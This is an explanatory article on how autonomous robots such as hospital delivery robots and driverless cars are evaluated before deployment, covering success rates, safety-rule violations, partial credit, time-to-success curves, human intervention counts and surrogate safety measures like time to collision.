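# How to evaluate autonomous robots before they are deployed

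## What does it mean to evaluate a robot that makes its own decisions?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements without a person directing each one. Driverless cars are the best-known kind. Others include delivery robots on pavements, humanoids, and robot arms that have learned to handle objects. Evaluating such a robot before deployment means collecting evidence about how it behaves in conditions like those it will work in, and using that evidence to decide whether it may start work, where, and under whose supervision.

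Some machine decisions are easy to check. A car's anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure when a sensor reading crosses a fixed limit, so an engineer can test what the brakes do across the sensor's whole range. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) puts this kind of thresholding at one end of a scale. At the other end are machines that take in many inputs at once, build and update an internal picture of the world, work out possible courses of action and choose one.

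Robot makers draw a similar contrast, Mint reported in July 2026. They call traditional welding and loading robots, which follow fixed rules and give a constant result, "deterministic", and humanoids that run on artificial intelligence "probabilistic". The labels are crude, but the distinction matters for testing. A probabilistic robot can move differently when it meets the same scene twice, so one good run is weak evidence about the next.

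### A robot on a hospital ward

An invented example will help introduce the basic vocabulary. A robot has a wheeled base, one arm with a gripper, several cameras and a microphone. A nurse asks it to bring a blanket to bed twelve. It drives to the store room, picks up a blanket, carries it along the corridor and holds it out until the patient has a grip on it.

Moxi, a robot from Diligent Robotics, already does part of this job. In five years of operations, it has delivered medications and laboratory samples in more than 25 US hospitals (Diligent Robotics, 2026). The company's founder, Andrea Thomaz, describes hospital hallways as tight spaces full of fast-moving people, doors and carts, and says the first generation of Moxi often had to move cautiously as a result.

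A robot's *policy* is the program that turns what it senses into what it does next, usually a trained neural network. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a policy as π(A | o), the probability of a set of actions A given an observation o. For the ward robot, o would contain the current camera images, the nurse's instruction and the positions of the robot's own joints. A would be a short run of future movements, which the arm and wheels carry out while the network prepares the next run. A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that takes images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. Most recent models have between three and seven billion adjustable numbers. Testers can't read a rule for handing over a blanket from those numbers,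 so they learn how the robot does it mainly by watching.

A *rollout*, or trial, is one complete attempt at a task, real or simulated. The *success rate* is the share of rollouts that meet the test's criterion for completing the task.

The *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions (places, weather, users, tasks) in which the makers intend a system to work. For the ward robot, it might cover one adult ward with level floors, day and night, and items under two kilograms. It might exclude medicines, intensive care and any corridor during an evacuation. The boundary needs testing too, because a bed with a patient in it can roll into the robot's path from an excluded part of the hospital.

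Even inside the stated domain, conditions can differ from those in which a policy learned or passed its tests. This difference, called a *distribution shift*, can go unnoticed. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that folded T-shirts with two robot arms. It succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from four starting arrangements of the shirt. After the laboratory was reorganised, the team ran it eight more times from the same arrangements, and it failed every time. If the true success rate had still been 65 percent, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. The team suspected a distribution shift, and could do so only because it had recorded the starting arrangements and reproduced them.

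### Why nobody can test every situation

Suppose the hospital's engineers list ten conditions that could change how a delivery goes: the light, the floor, the item, its place on the shelf, the number of people in the corridor, the background noise, the speaker's accent, the patient's posture, the height of the bed and the clutter beside it. If each condition has ten levels, there are 10^10, or ten billion, combinations. At five minutes a rollout, one robot working without a break would need about 95,000 years to try each combination once.

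Ten thousand simulated wards, each running at ten times real speed, would test every combination on the list in a little under a year. But an eleventh condition would increase that to nine and a half years, and a twelfth to 95. Even then, one rollout per combination would not give a failure rate for a policy whose actions vary from run to run. People writing the list are also likely to leave off conditions such as a laboratory reorganisation.

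When there are too many possible situations to count, evaluators usually test a random sample. This requires some knowledge of how often each situation will come up in service, and Sparrow and colleagues point out that testers of autonomous systems are unlikely to have it.

Testers therefore group situations. *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, examines a ten-month test campaign on a disinfection robot whose ultraviolet lamps must switch off when a person comes near. The robot's engineers limited what the study calls "test case explosion" with equivalence partitioning, a standard software technique in which testers sort the possible inputs into classes that the system should handle alike and test a few from each class.

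A learned policy can perform very differently in scenes that a person would readily put in the same class and say it should handle alike. LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is the benchmark that developers of vision-language-action models report most widely. According to Kadam and Parsa, two models, OpenVLA and π0, fell from above 90 percent success to zero when researchers moved LIBERO's objects slightly from their positions in training. A later model, π0.5, held up better and kept 38 percent on one group of tasks.

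### The stages of an evaluation

Testers can try only a few of the possible situations, so they have to choose ones from which they can learn about the rest. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, argue that the steps of a test are the same for autonomous systems as for any other. Testers identify the tasks, the outcomes they can measure, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and a set of test points that supports inferences across the conditions. The difference is in how well the standard techniques for each step work.

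Over the life of a project, evaluators state the robot's intended use, choose measures, test it in simulation, run controlled physical trials and then supervised field trials, decide whether to deploy it, and monitor it if they do.

For the ward robot, stating the intended use means writing down the operational design domain and the tasks before anyone has results that might tempt them to change the scope. Evaluators also choose the measures before the first rollout. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three of their group watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated above the table, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of them scored this as a failure and the third as a success. They advise that the designer of the behaviour should write the criterion and somebody else should do the scoring, since a second reader is more likely to find gaps in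 it.

Simulation comes next because it is cheap and cannot injure anyone. Evaluators can test a policy in thousands of simulated wards and reject versions that fail in most of them. The weakness of simulation is the *simulation-to-real gap*, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the physical robot.

In controlled physical trials, testers run the real robot in a room they have arranged, such as a mock ward with volunteers in the beds. They can increase the difficulty gradually. The disinfection robot's engineers first tested its detection of people while the robot stood still, then added obstructions and movement, and tested the complete disinfection routine later. They also ran two kinds of session in real buildings. In exploratory sessions, held two or three times a week, a developer tried to make the robot fail. In endurance sessions, the team worked full-time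 for a week from a written plan, which included failures found in the exploratory sessions.

Supervised field trials test the robot in its actual workplace, with people ready to intervene. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) evaluated three service robots in stages, starting with a workshop to agree on the measures, then moving to a laboratory or closed-off area, and finally to a public site. In a closed-off section of a railway-station underpass in Ulm, a sweeping robot removed ten of ten coffee spills. On a later visit, in the public underpass, it smeared the coffee around. Each result comes from a single cleaning run, so the public setting may not have caused the difference, but if the project had stopped after the earlier visit, it would have recorded a perfect score for coffee.

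A litter-collecting robot on a public lawn in Munich missed 7 of the 23 items the evaluators had laid out, mostly because it steered around people and so never reached the litter near them. The robot was right to avoid people, but doing so lowered its cleaning score. The ward robot would face the same conflict each time it waited for a patient with a walking frame.

A hospital could approve the robot with restrictions, such as allowing deliveries to nurses but not to patients, or requiring a staff member to walk alongside. Porter and colleagues describe a gradual approach, which they compare to the training of medical residents. The robot first enters service with only its least risky skill, under supervision, while its software records what it would have done with the riskier ones. Good records then justify giving it more freedom. The ward robot might begin by leaving blankets on a table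 at the nurses' station and logging the handovers it would have attempted. When the stakes are high enough, the developer justifies the decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Monitoring follows the trials because both the ward and the robot change. Diligent Robotics trains the model behind its new Moxi robot on data from robots in service and turns the results into software updates. After a few updates, the robot on the ward may be running a different policy from the one tested in the trials.

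### What a complete result contains

A report on the invented robot might read as follows. The robot ran policy version 3.2 in 100 rollouts in the mock ward, in daylight, with a seated adult volunteer. In 87 of them, it placed the item in the volunteer's hand without dropping it or touching anything else. The 95 percent *confidence interval* for the success rate is 79 to 92 percent. A supervisor stopped the robot in four of the 13 failures.

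If the whole experiment were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate. The interval widens quickly with fewer rollouts. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty after ten rollouts at roughly 30 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds about half the time.

Published results often lack one or more of these parts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists model and code versions, experimental conditions, measures and failures among the details a reproducible result needs. Versions are easy to lose track of. The three service robots changed continually over three years, and Memmesheimer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically record the exact software on each.

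The choice of what to count can greatly change a robot's reported results. For the 41-minute run on the Munich lawn, the robot's internal log showed 219 collected items, compared with the 23 that the evaluators had laid out and could check. The log included litter already in the park and some rotten leaves that the software had classed as cigarette butts. A count of completed jobs is also not a success rate. Children's Hospital Los Angeles credits its Moxi robots with more than 40,000 deliveries, an impressive record of use, but the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts.

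Human help is the detail most often left out of published evaluations. According to *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), readers may have no way of knowing how often somebody stopped the robot, readjusted a camera or reset the scene after a failure. Two robots with the same success rate could therefore need very different amounts of staff time, which a hospital would want to know before buying either.

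### Ranking policies and judging fitness

Researchers mostly evaluate policies to find out which is better, but a hospital needs to know whether a particular robot is good enough. Showing that one policy is better than another may not answer that. If policy A hands over a cup of water in 60 percent of trials and policy B in 40 percent, A is clearly better, but neither is reliable enough for a hospital ward.

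Ranking policies and judging whether a robot is fit for use call for different experiments. RoboArena, which Kadam and Parsa describe, ranks policies. Evaluators at seven institutions use the same model of robot, run two policies on it without knowing which is which, and record the better one. More than 600 such comparisons produced a more accurate ranking than a single central evaluation. Conditions can vary a good deal between comparisons because both policies in a pair face the same ones, such as poor lighting. A judgement of fitness has to account for the lighting itself, because staff on the ward need to know if the robot drops cups in dim rooms.

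Estimating one policy's success rate and comparing several policies also require different statistics. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) estimates a range of plausible success rates for each policy, and compares policies by running a separate test on every pair. Comparing k policies takes k(k − 1)/2 tests, or ten for five policies. Only the estimate for a single policy can be checked against a minimum standard, and only for the conditions of the trials.

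Most published benchmarks are used to rank policies. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) counted 79 papers that reported results on LIBERO in March 2026 alone. It also observes that researchers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods to lead on those. Its ideal test of a benchmark is whether it ranks policies in the same order as a representative set of real tasks does. A benchmark could pass that test and still not show a hospital whether the top-ranked policy was safe to use.

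Part of the reason is that a benchmark's criterion for success covers so little. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a benchmark for laboratory robots can record a task as complete without establishing that the robot delivered the right quantity or kept a specimen sterile and intact, so a robot can score highly and still be unusable in any laboratory. The policy is also only one component of the robot that is deployed on the ward. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a doctoral thesis, draws on the history of driverless cars to argue that reliability in rare situations comes from many mechanisms working together, not from a better model or more data alone. For the ward robot, these would include the emergency stop, the speed limit near beds and the software that detects a failing grasp. A fitness evaluation has to test them together with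 the policy.

An evaluation also has to weigh failures by their consequences. A success rate counts a blanket dropped on the floor and a gripper caught in a patient's drip line as one failed rollout each.

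## What should be measured besides whether the task was completed?

NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, a July 2026 article about the RoboLab benchmark, describes a robot arm that is told to put all the plastic bottles away in the bin. The arm also puts in an orange, but the rollout counts as a success because every bottle is in the bin. In a hospital store room, the same mistake might put a sterile dressing in the bin, and staff would then have to throw it away.

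A robot can reach the right end state but perform the task badly, for example by hitting a shelf, dropping the item twice or hovering over a patient's tray for a minute. *Eval-Actions* (2026), which grades the quality of robot movements, lists smoothness, visible collisions, repeated attempts and efficiency among the ways two completed runs of the same task can differ.

### Rules broken on the way to success

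*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a robot completes a task unsafely. Each of its 200 simulated household tasks has a safety rule that is separate from the goal. In one group of tasks, the robot must put the lid on a container before carrying it. In another, it must take an item out of crowded tableware without toppling anything.

The team writes each rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, and compiles it into a small state machine. At every step of the simulation, the machine checks conditions such as whether the lid is on and whether the container has left the table. If the container leaves the table before the lid is on, the machine enters a "violated" state that it cannot leave. The rollout continues, so the robot can still complete the task. Each rollout therefore ends as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe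 failure.

Among four policies trained on the benchmark's demonstrations, between 6 and 21 percent of successful rollouts broke a rule. Two of them, π0 and π0.5, had almost the same success rate (32.0 and 31.8 percent), but π0 broke a rule in 23.8 percent of its rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5 percent.

Counting violations alone would be misleading too, because a robot that does nothing breaks no rules. Before the extra training, the models completed at most 1.8 percent of tasks, yet 78 to 83 percent of their rollouts were free of violations. In half to four-fifths of those clean rollouts, the arm never touched an object that mattered to the task. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate in two:

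violation rate = share of rollouts in which the robot touches a relevant object × violation rate within those rollouts

For π0.5, training raised the first factor from 41 to 84 percent and cut the second from 54 to 21 percent, so the overall violation rate fell slightly, from 22.3 to 17.5 percent. SmolVLA, a smaller model, also became safer once it touched something, but its overall violation rate more than doubled, from 16.8 to 37.3 percent, because it acted far more often. A buyer who looked only at the overall rate would choose the untrained version of SmolVLA.

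Some researchers use a stricter definition of success. *RLMM-Flow* (2026), a study of robots with an arm on a moving base, counts a rollout as successful only if the gripper finishes within 4 cm and 20 degrees of its target and the whole movement is free of collisions. This criterion makes a success more informative but a failure harder to interpret, since the robot may have crashed or the gripper may have stopped 5 cm short. For that reason, the study reports the collision rate separately. That rate counts each rollout with a collision once, so it doesn't distinguish one collision from ten.

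None of these counts includes near misses. If a gripper passes a centimetre from a drip line without touching it, only a surrogate safety measure, such as time to collision, will show how close it came.

### Partial credit

An evaluation should also measure how much of the task the robot completed before it failed. *RoboLab* divides each task into subtasks and each subtask into events, such as grasping the object, holding it over the destination and releasing it. The score for a rollout is the weighted share of these events that the robot completed, with equal weights unless the tester changes them. On RoboLab's complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 13.5 percent of rollouts but had an average score of 0.44. Its failed rollouts averaged 0.35, which means it completed about a third of the task on average when it failed.

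Developers can use separate scores for each stage of a task to see what to fix. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for diagnosing failures in fine handling tasks, scores grasping, aligning and inserting separately when a robot puts a peg in a hole. Two policies could both have success rates near zero even though one never grips the peg and the other fails only at the last push. Partial credit can also reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. Another paper with the same main title, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), presents a statistical method for comparing policies that needs up to 70 percent fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. The method distinguished policies sooner when it used task progress instead of plain success or failure.

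Weighting the milestones, even equally, is a judgement about what matters. With equal weights, a robot that grasps a cup of tea, carries it to the bed and drops it on the patient has reached two of the four milestones and earns half the credit. A robot that never moves earns none, although the patient would be better off with it. Milestones also work only for tasks with definite steps. *RoboLab* acknowledges that its scoring fails for an instruction such as "clean up all the laundry", for which a person has to judge the result.

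*PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a learned model to estimate task progress throughout a rollout, which shows when the robot stalls or undoes its own work. In a microphone handover task, one policy was highly efficient in the rollouts it completed but seldom recovered after going off course. Averaging quality over successful rollouts alone would make such a policy look better than it is.

### Smoothness and speed

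Path length is the total distance the gripper travels. If pₖ is its position at time step k, the path length is the sum of the distances ‖pₖ₊₁ − pₖ‖. A shorter path usually means the robot did the task more directly.

*RoboLab* measures smoothness with spectral arc length. This metric breaks the gripper's speed over time into frequencies, much as an audio program breaks a sound into pitches, and plots the strength of each frequency as a curve. The score is the curve's length with a minus sign in front. Stopping and starting adds bumps that lengthen the curve, so jerky movements have more negative scores and smooth ones are closer to zero.

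NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 was the smoothest of the five policies tested on RoboLab, with a smoothness score of −6.9, but it succeeded in only 7.2 percent of rollouts. π0.5 scored −8.3 and succeeded in 28 percent. The difference in smoothness is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.6 for one policy and 6.7 for the other.

The diagnostic framework in *Beyond Binary Success* has a simpler measure, which it calls stability:

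stability = exp(−average of ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖)

Here aₜ is the robot's action at step t, so the average measures how much the action typically changes from one step to the next. High stability with low success suggests that the robot moves in a controlled way but in the wrong direction. If stability is low and success is moderate, the robot may be reaching its goal by constantly correcting itself. But a robot that holds still gets a perfect stability score of 1. The score also depends on how often a policy issues commands. For the same movement, a policy that sends 50 positions a second takes smaller steps than one that sends 10, so it gets a higher stability score.

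NVIDIA treats faster motion as better, on the grounds that people prefer it. At π0.5's average speed of 5.4 cm per second, moving a cup one metre takes about 19 seconds, and few people would want it slower. Measures of comfort and trust are needed to find out whether someone lying in bed wants a robot arm to move toward them faster.

### Wording, clutter and task length

A single success rate also averages over conditions that make a task easier or harder. *RoboLab* varies some of these conditions. It has 120 tasks in which a robot arm picks up and places objects on a table, and each policy attempts each task ten times. The policies learned from recordings of real robots and had no training in RoboLab's simulated scenes, so they could not score well by memorising the scenes.

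Every task in *RoboLab* has three wordings: vague, default and specific. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded 28.0 percent of the time with the default wording and 15.3 percent with the vague one. According to NVIDIA, too much detail sometimes lowered performance too. *RoboLab* argues that a policy that understood the task would do about equally well however someone phrased it. That seems too strong for some instructions. If a nurse says "bring him something warm", the right response may be to ask whether she means a blanket or a drink, but a robot would get no credit for asking in a test that only checks where the objects end up.

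Most policies also succeeded less often as the number of objects on the table increased, although π0.5 still completed some tasks in crowded scenes. Longer tasks were even harder, and no policy completed more than four complex subtasks.

The number of subtasks is a crude measure of a task's difficulty. π0.5 succeeded in about 20 percent of rollouts on tasks with seven subtasks, but in none on tasks with slightly fewer or more. *RoboLab* traces the successes to a single task, putting cubes and blocks into a bin, which repeats one simple movement and needs no planning. A policy that got each such movement right 80 percent of the time, independently, would complete seven in a row 21 percent of the time. Subtasks that depend on each other, such as opening a cabinet before putting a mug in it, seem to be much harder.

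To find out which conditions matter most, RoboLab also moved the cameras by random amounts and trained a neural network to estimate how far each camera had probably been from its normal position when a rollout succeeded. Successes clustered tightly around the normal position for the camera on the robot's wrist and were more spread out for the camera beside the table, so the policies could cope much better with a shifted table camera. On two simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 85 percent of rollouts when the table camera was moved and 60 percent when the wrist camera was moved. A hospital could use a result like this to decide what its staff should check each morning.

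RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, which uses real robots, but two unrelated rankings of four policies would match by chance one time in 24. RoboLab's tasks also mostly involve rigid objects on a table, so they don't test whether a robot can handle something soft, like the ward robot's blanket.

### PhAIL and the distribution of time to success

Any success rate depends on how long the tester is willing to wait. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) proposes recording the time of every success and comparing the whole distribution. PhAIL, short for Physical AI Leaderboard, is a benchmark in which a real robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. It compares four policies: π0.5, GR00T N1.6, SmolVLA and ACT, which is an older and simpler design. All four had extra training on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of robot operation.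 A scheduler chose at random which policy ran next, and the person supervising the arm didn't know which it was.

The basic measurement is T, the time the robot takes to place one item, counted from the previous successful placement. The curve F(t) gives the probability that T is at most t. For example, F(30 seconds) is the success rate with a 30-second limit. The curve rises early if the policy is fast and ends up high if it is reliable.

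Some failures are unrecoverable, such as when the robot loses the item outside the bins, drops it and never collects it, or does something that makes the supervisor press the safety stop. Arkhangelskiy records each of these as T = ∞. The curve therefore levels off below 1, and the gap between that level and 1 is the rate of unrecoverable failure.

Running out of time is different, because the robot might have succeeded a minute later. The tester knows only that T is longer than the time already spent. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and PhAIL uses their solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It counts an unfinished attempt as still in progress until it was cut off, and leaves it out of the calculation after that.

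PhAIL compares the policy's times with those of people who did the task by remote control, using the same arm in the same set-up. These people use the same gripper as the policy, so the difference in times comes mostly from the control. A person working by hand would be faster partly because hands are better than grippers. For each of the four objects, PhAIL divides the human's average time by the policy's, counting any time over 240 seconds, including infinity, as 240. The average of these ratios is the policy's human-relative throughput.

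| | Average time per item (capped at 240 s) | Human-relative throughput (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Human operating the robot | 10.5 s | 100% |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% (12.2–15.7) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% (12.0–15.2) |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% (9.2–13.2) |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% (5.7–7.5) |

The best policies took about seven times as long per item as the human operator. They fell furthest behind on the slowest items, so a uniformly faster arm would not eliminate the difference. The result covers only one robot and one kind of task. Each policy also used its developers' default training settings, so careful tuning might change how the policies rank. The ratio excludes the time people spend resetting the scene and helping the robot, which a warehouse would have to include.

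Two policies' curves can end at the same height even if the policies fail in different ways. In the paper's breakdown, ACT lost the most items outside the bins, 5.7 percent, but never needed a safety stop. SmolVLA lost 4.9 percent and needed a stop in 12.2 percent of episodes. The headline results give higher stop rates, 2.0 percent for ACT and 18.6 percent for SmolVLA, so the exact figures are uncertain, but SmolVLA needed far more stops in both sets of results.

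### When two curves cross

Suppose the hospital tests two policies for loading supplies from a shelf into the ward robot's tray, with 100 items for each policy. Policy A is faster but loses more items. It loads 60 items in 10 seconds each and 10 in 30 seconds each, and knocks the other 30 behind the shelf, where the robot can't reach them. Policy B loads 30 items in 20 seconds each and 60 in 40 seconds each, and loses the other 10.

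| Time limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 60% | 0% |
| 20 s | 60% | 30% |
| 30 s | 70% | 30% |
| 40 s | 70% | 90% |
| 240 s | 70% | 90% |

With a limit of 30 seconds, A wins by 40 percentage points. With a limit of 40 seconds, B wins by 20.

Whether A or B has the lower average time depends on the cap, which is the time counted for each lost item. With a cap of 60 seconds, A's average is (60 × 10 + 10 × 30 + 30 × 60) / 100 = 27 seconds, and B's is (30 × 20 + 60 × 40 + 10 × 60) / 100 = 36 seconds. With a cap of 240 seconds, A's average rises to 81 seconds and B's to only 54. The order changes at a cap of 105 seconds.

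PhAIL's curves also cross, and three policies each led on a different measure. GR00T N1.6 had the highest success rate with a 30-second limit, at 51 percent, compared with 47 percent for π0.5 and 44 percent for ACT. π0.5 was narrowly ahead on throughput relative to a human. ACT was the most likely to place an item faster than the human, because it had more very quick successes.

### How many trials a binary score needs

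Detecting a small difference between two policies takes many rollouts when each one is recorded only as a success or a failure. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts for each object, assuming an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number rises from 600 to 1,500 as the share of pairs on which the two policies get different results rises from 10 to 25 percent. The paper's formula gives about 310 to 780 pairs, so the published range appears to count both policies' rollouts. The 13 earlier studies that the paper surveys typically used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition.

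PhAIL instead finds the largest vertical gap between the two policies' curves for each of the four objects, then averages those gaps. The analyst then pools both policies' results, repeatedly draws two random groups from the pool and checks how often the gap between them is as large. This test could reliably tell GR00T N1.6 from ACT with 25 rollouts per object and π0.5 from ACT with 30. It couldn't tell π0.5 from GR00T N1.6, which the paper estimates would take about 45 rollouts per object.

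Arkhangelskiy puts the saving at roughly thirtyfold. Counting pairs consistently would make it closer to fifteenfold. The comparison also somewhat favors the new test, which has to detect average gaps of 12 to 18 points, while the binary test has to detect a gap of five. In addition, the new test shows only that two policies differ. It would quickly detect a difference between policies A and B above, but the hospital would still have to decide whether it prefers speed or fewer lost items.

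### How much help the robot needs

The natural measures of human help are the number of interventions per hour of operation and the duration of each one. Interventions include putting a dropped item back in the gripper and *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere provides anything from advice to direct control.

Suppose two ward robots each complete six deliveries an hour. One needs three minutes of help every ten hours, or 18 seconds per hour. The other needs three minutes of help four times an hour, or 12 minutes per hour. If a nurse would take four minutes per delivery, six deliveries would take 24 minutes, so helping the second robot uses up half the time it was supposed to save.

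Companies rarely publish how often people help their robots. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that the senator asked seven US developers of driverless vehicles how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say. At most of the companies, these staff answer requests for guidance or approve a manoeuvre when it is unclear how to proceed, but they don't steer. Tesla's staff are also allowed to drive the car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, which is much more help and should be counted separately.

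Waymo disclosed that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance staff working at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. One person for every 43 vehicles is too few for constant remote driving, but the ratio is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. If every car is on the road and each request takes 30 seconds, staff who are busy half the time would help each car an average of 1.4 times an hour, while staff who are busy 5 percent of the time would help each car about once every seven hours.

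The quality of the help a robot gets from remote human assistants also matters. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to a federal investigation cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says its cars can reject such advice, so an evaluation should include some bad advice and record how often the robot follows it.

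Intervention counts can also mislead. California used to require companies testing driverless cars to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automated driving system was switched off during a test. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the state dropped the requirement because the counts gave no meaningful insight into safety. The counts included routine and precautionary takeovers, so a company that told its test drivers to be careful would look worse than one that let them wait longer before taking over.

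California's new rules, which took effect in stages from April 2026, require data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. This is a better measure of failure, but the manufacturer is the first to judge why the driver took over. Testers can avoid relying on that judgement alone by logging every intervention with its reason and the sensor data from the moments before it.

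### What a buyer needs and what a developer needs

Milestone scores, path length and smoothness are mainly useful for research. Developers can use them to find where a policy goes wrong and to compare versions with fewer trials. A hospital gains little from learning that a robot usually gets a third of the way through a delivery. Smoothness matters to the hospital if the robot carries open cups, but the amount spilled is a more direct measure.

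The important measures for deployment are the share of jobs finished within the allowed time, the rate of each kind of unrecoverable failure, the rate of safety-rule violations while the robot is working, and the staff time it uses. Where people share the space with the robot, evaluators should also measure comfort, trust, workload and injury. The hospital needs these figures both as averages and for the hard parts of the operational design domain, including vague requests and cluttered shelves.

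How much speed matters depends on the workplace. A parcel warehouse could hardly use an arm that takes seven times as long on its own as it does with a person operating it. On the ward, an extra minute at the shelf may not matter if the patient can wait ten minutes for a blanket. The hospital should set a time limit before the trials, because anyone who had already seen the results for policies A and B could make either one win by choosing a limit of 30 or 40 seconds.

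## How can the quality of a decision be judged apart from its outcome?

Suppose the ward robot takes a blind corner at full speed and nobody is there. It delivers the blanket on time, and the rollout counts as a success. The next day it slows down at the corner and stops for a patient, and a porter walking behind bumps into it. That rollout counts as a collision, but the hospital would still want the robot to behave as it did the second day.

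An outcome depends on luck as well as on the decision, and when harm is rare, most bad decisions cause none. If taking a corner fast causes a collision once in 1,000 passes, a test of 100 passes has a 90 percent chance of recording no collisions. Counting collisions can also lead evaluators to blame the robot for other people's mistakes. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a search program that counted every collision as a failure of the automated car. When researchers studied the cases it found, they held the pedestrian responsible for some of them.

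NIST's *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles* (2026), a project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, aims to measure the decision itself. An automated driving system connects to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, receives the state of the simulated world and sends back the vehicle's actions. The scenarios will come from US crash data and an existing scenario library. NIST plans four tiers of evaluation:

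| Tier | What it asks | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How close did the vehicle come to harm? | During the scenario |
| 2 | What is likely to happen next? | During the scenario |
| 3 | Was a better action available? | After the scenario |
| 4 | Do the same errors keep recurring? | After many scenarios |

This is a research plan, and no results from the four tiers appear to be public yet. NIST staff have also published a test plan for braking comfort, *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026).

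### Measuring how close it came

NIST's first tier uses three surrogate safety measures. *Time to collision* is the time left before two road users hit each other if both keep their present course and speed. *Deceleration rate to avoid a crash* is the gentlest steady braking that would prevent the collision. If d is the gap between two vehicles and v is the speed at which it is closing, then:

time to collision = d / v

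deceleration rate to avoid a crash = v² / 2d

A car that is 20 m behind a slower one and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 20 / 10 = 2 seconds. If it starts braking at once, it needs to brake at 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If it waits one second, the gap is 10 m and it needs 5 m/s². If it waits a second and a half, it needs 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage.

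Situations that are equally urgent by time to collision can require very different braking. A car closing a 40 m gap at 20 m/s also has two seconds left, but it needs to brake twice as hard as the first car. The ward robot, rolling toward a bed one metre away at 0.5 m/s, has the same two seconds but needs to decelerate at only 0.125 m/s². A warning threshold taken from road traffic would therefore make little sense in a hospital corridor.

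*Post-encroachment time* applies when paths cross. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at intersections, defines it as the interval between one road user leaving the crossing point and another arriving there. If a pedestrian leaves the crossing point when a car is 6 m from it and travelling at a steady 4 m/s, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds.

Time to collision and post-encroachment time each fail to capture some near misses. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) could not calculate time to collision when the pedestrian and the vehicle were not on a collision course, and calculated post-encroachment time only for people who crossed in front of the vehicle. Borsos, Farah and colleagues write in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?* that road users who are not strictly on a collision course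 may still take evasive action as if they were. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that post-encroachment time can be observed only once the encounter is over. A live monitor therefore has to predict it by assuming how both parties will move.

It is also unclear how well surrogate measures predict injury. The 2023 review *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* calls the relationship between traffic conflicts and observed crashes "a critical research need". Lu, He and colleagues, in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, compared six measures and noted that the field lacked a comprehensive way to judge their validity. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation sets a lower standard, under which surrogate measures should rank road designs correctly by safety, even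 if they don't match the number of crashes.

A hospital still couldn't tell from a correct ranking how many people a robot would hurt. None of the three formulas includes the robot's weight or the patient's frailty. NIST plans to check its measures on a physical research vehicle. This test can show whether the simulator and the vehicle give similar readings, but linking those readings to injuries would require injury data.

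### Predicting and replaying

The second tier simulates forward from the present moment to estimate what is likely to happen. For the ward robot entering the blind corner, testers could run 1,000 continuations in which people appear as often as they do in the real corridor. If 12 end in a collision, the decision to go fast carries a 1.2 percent risk of collision, even if the corridor was empty on the day.

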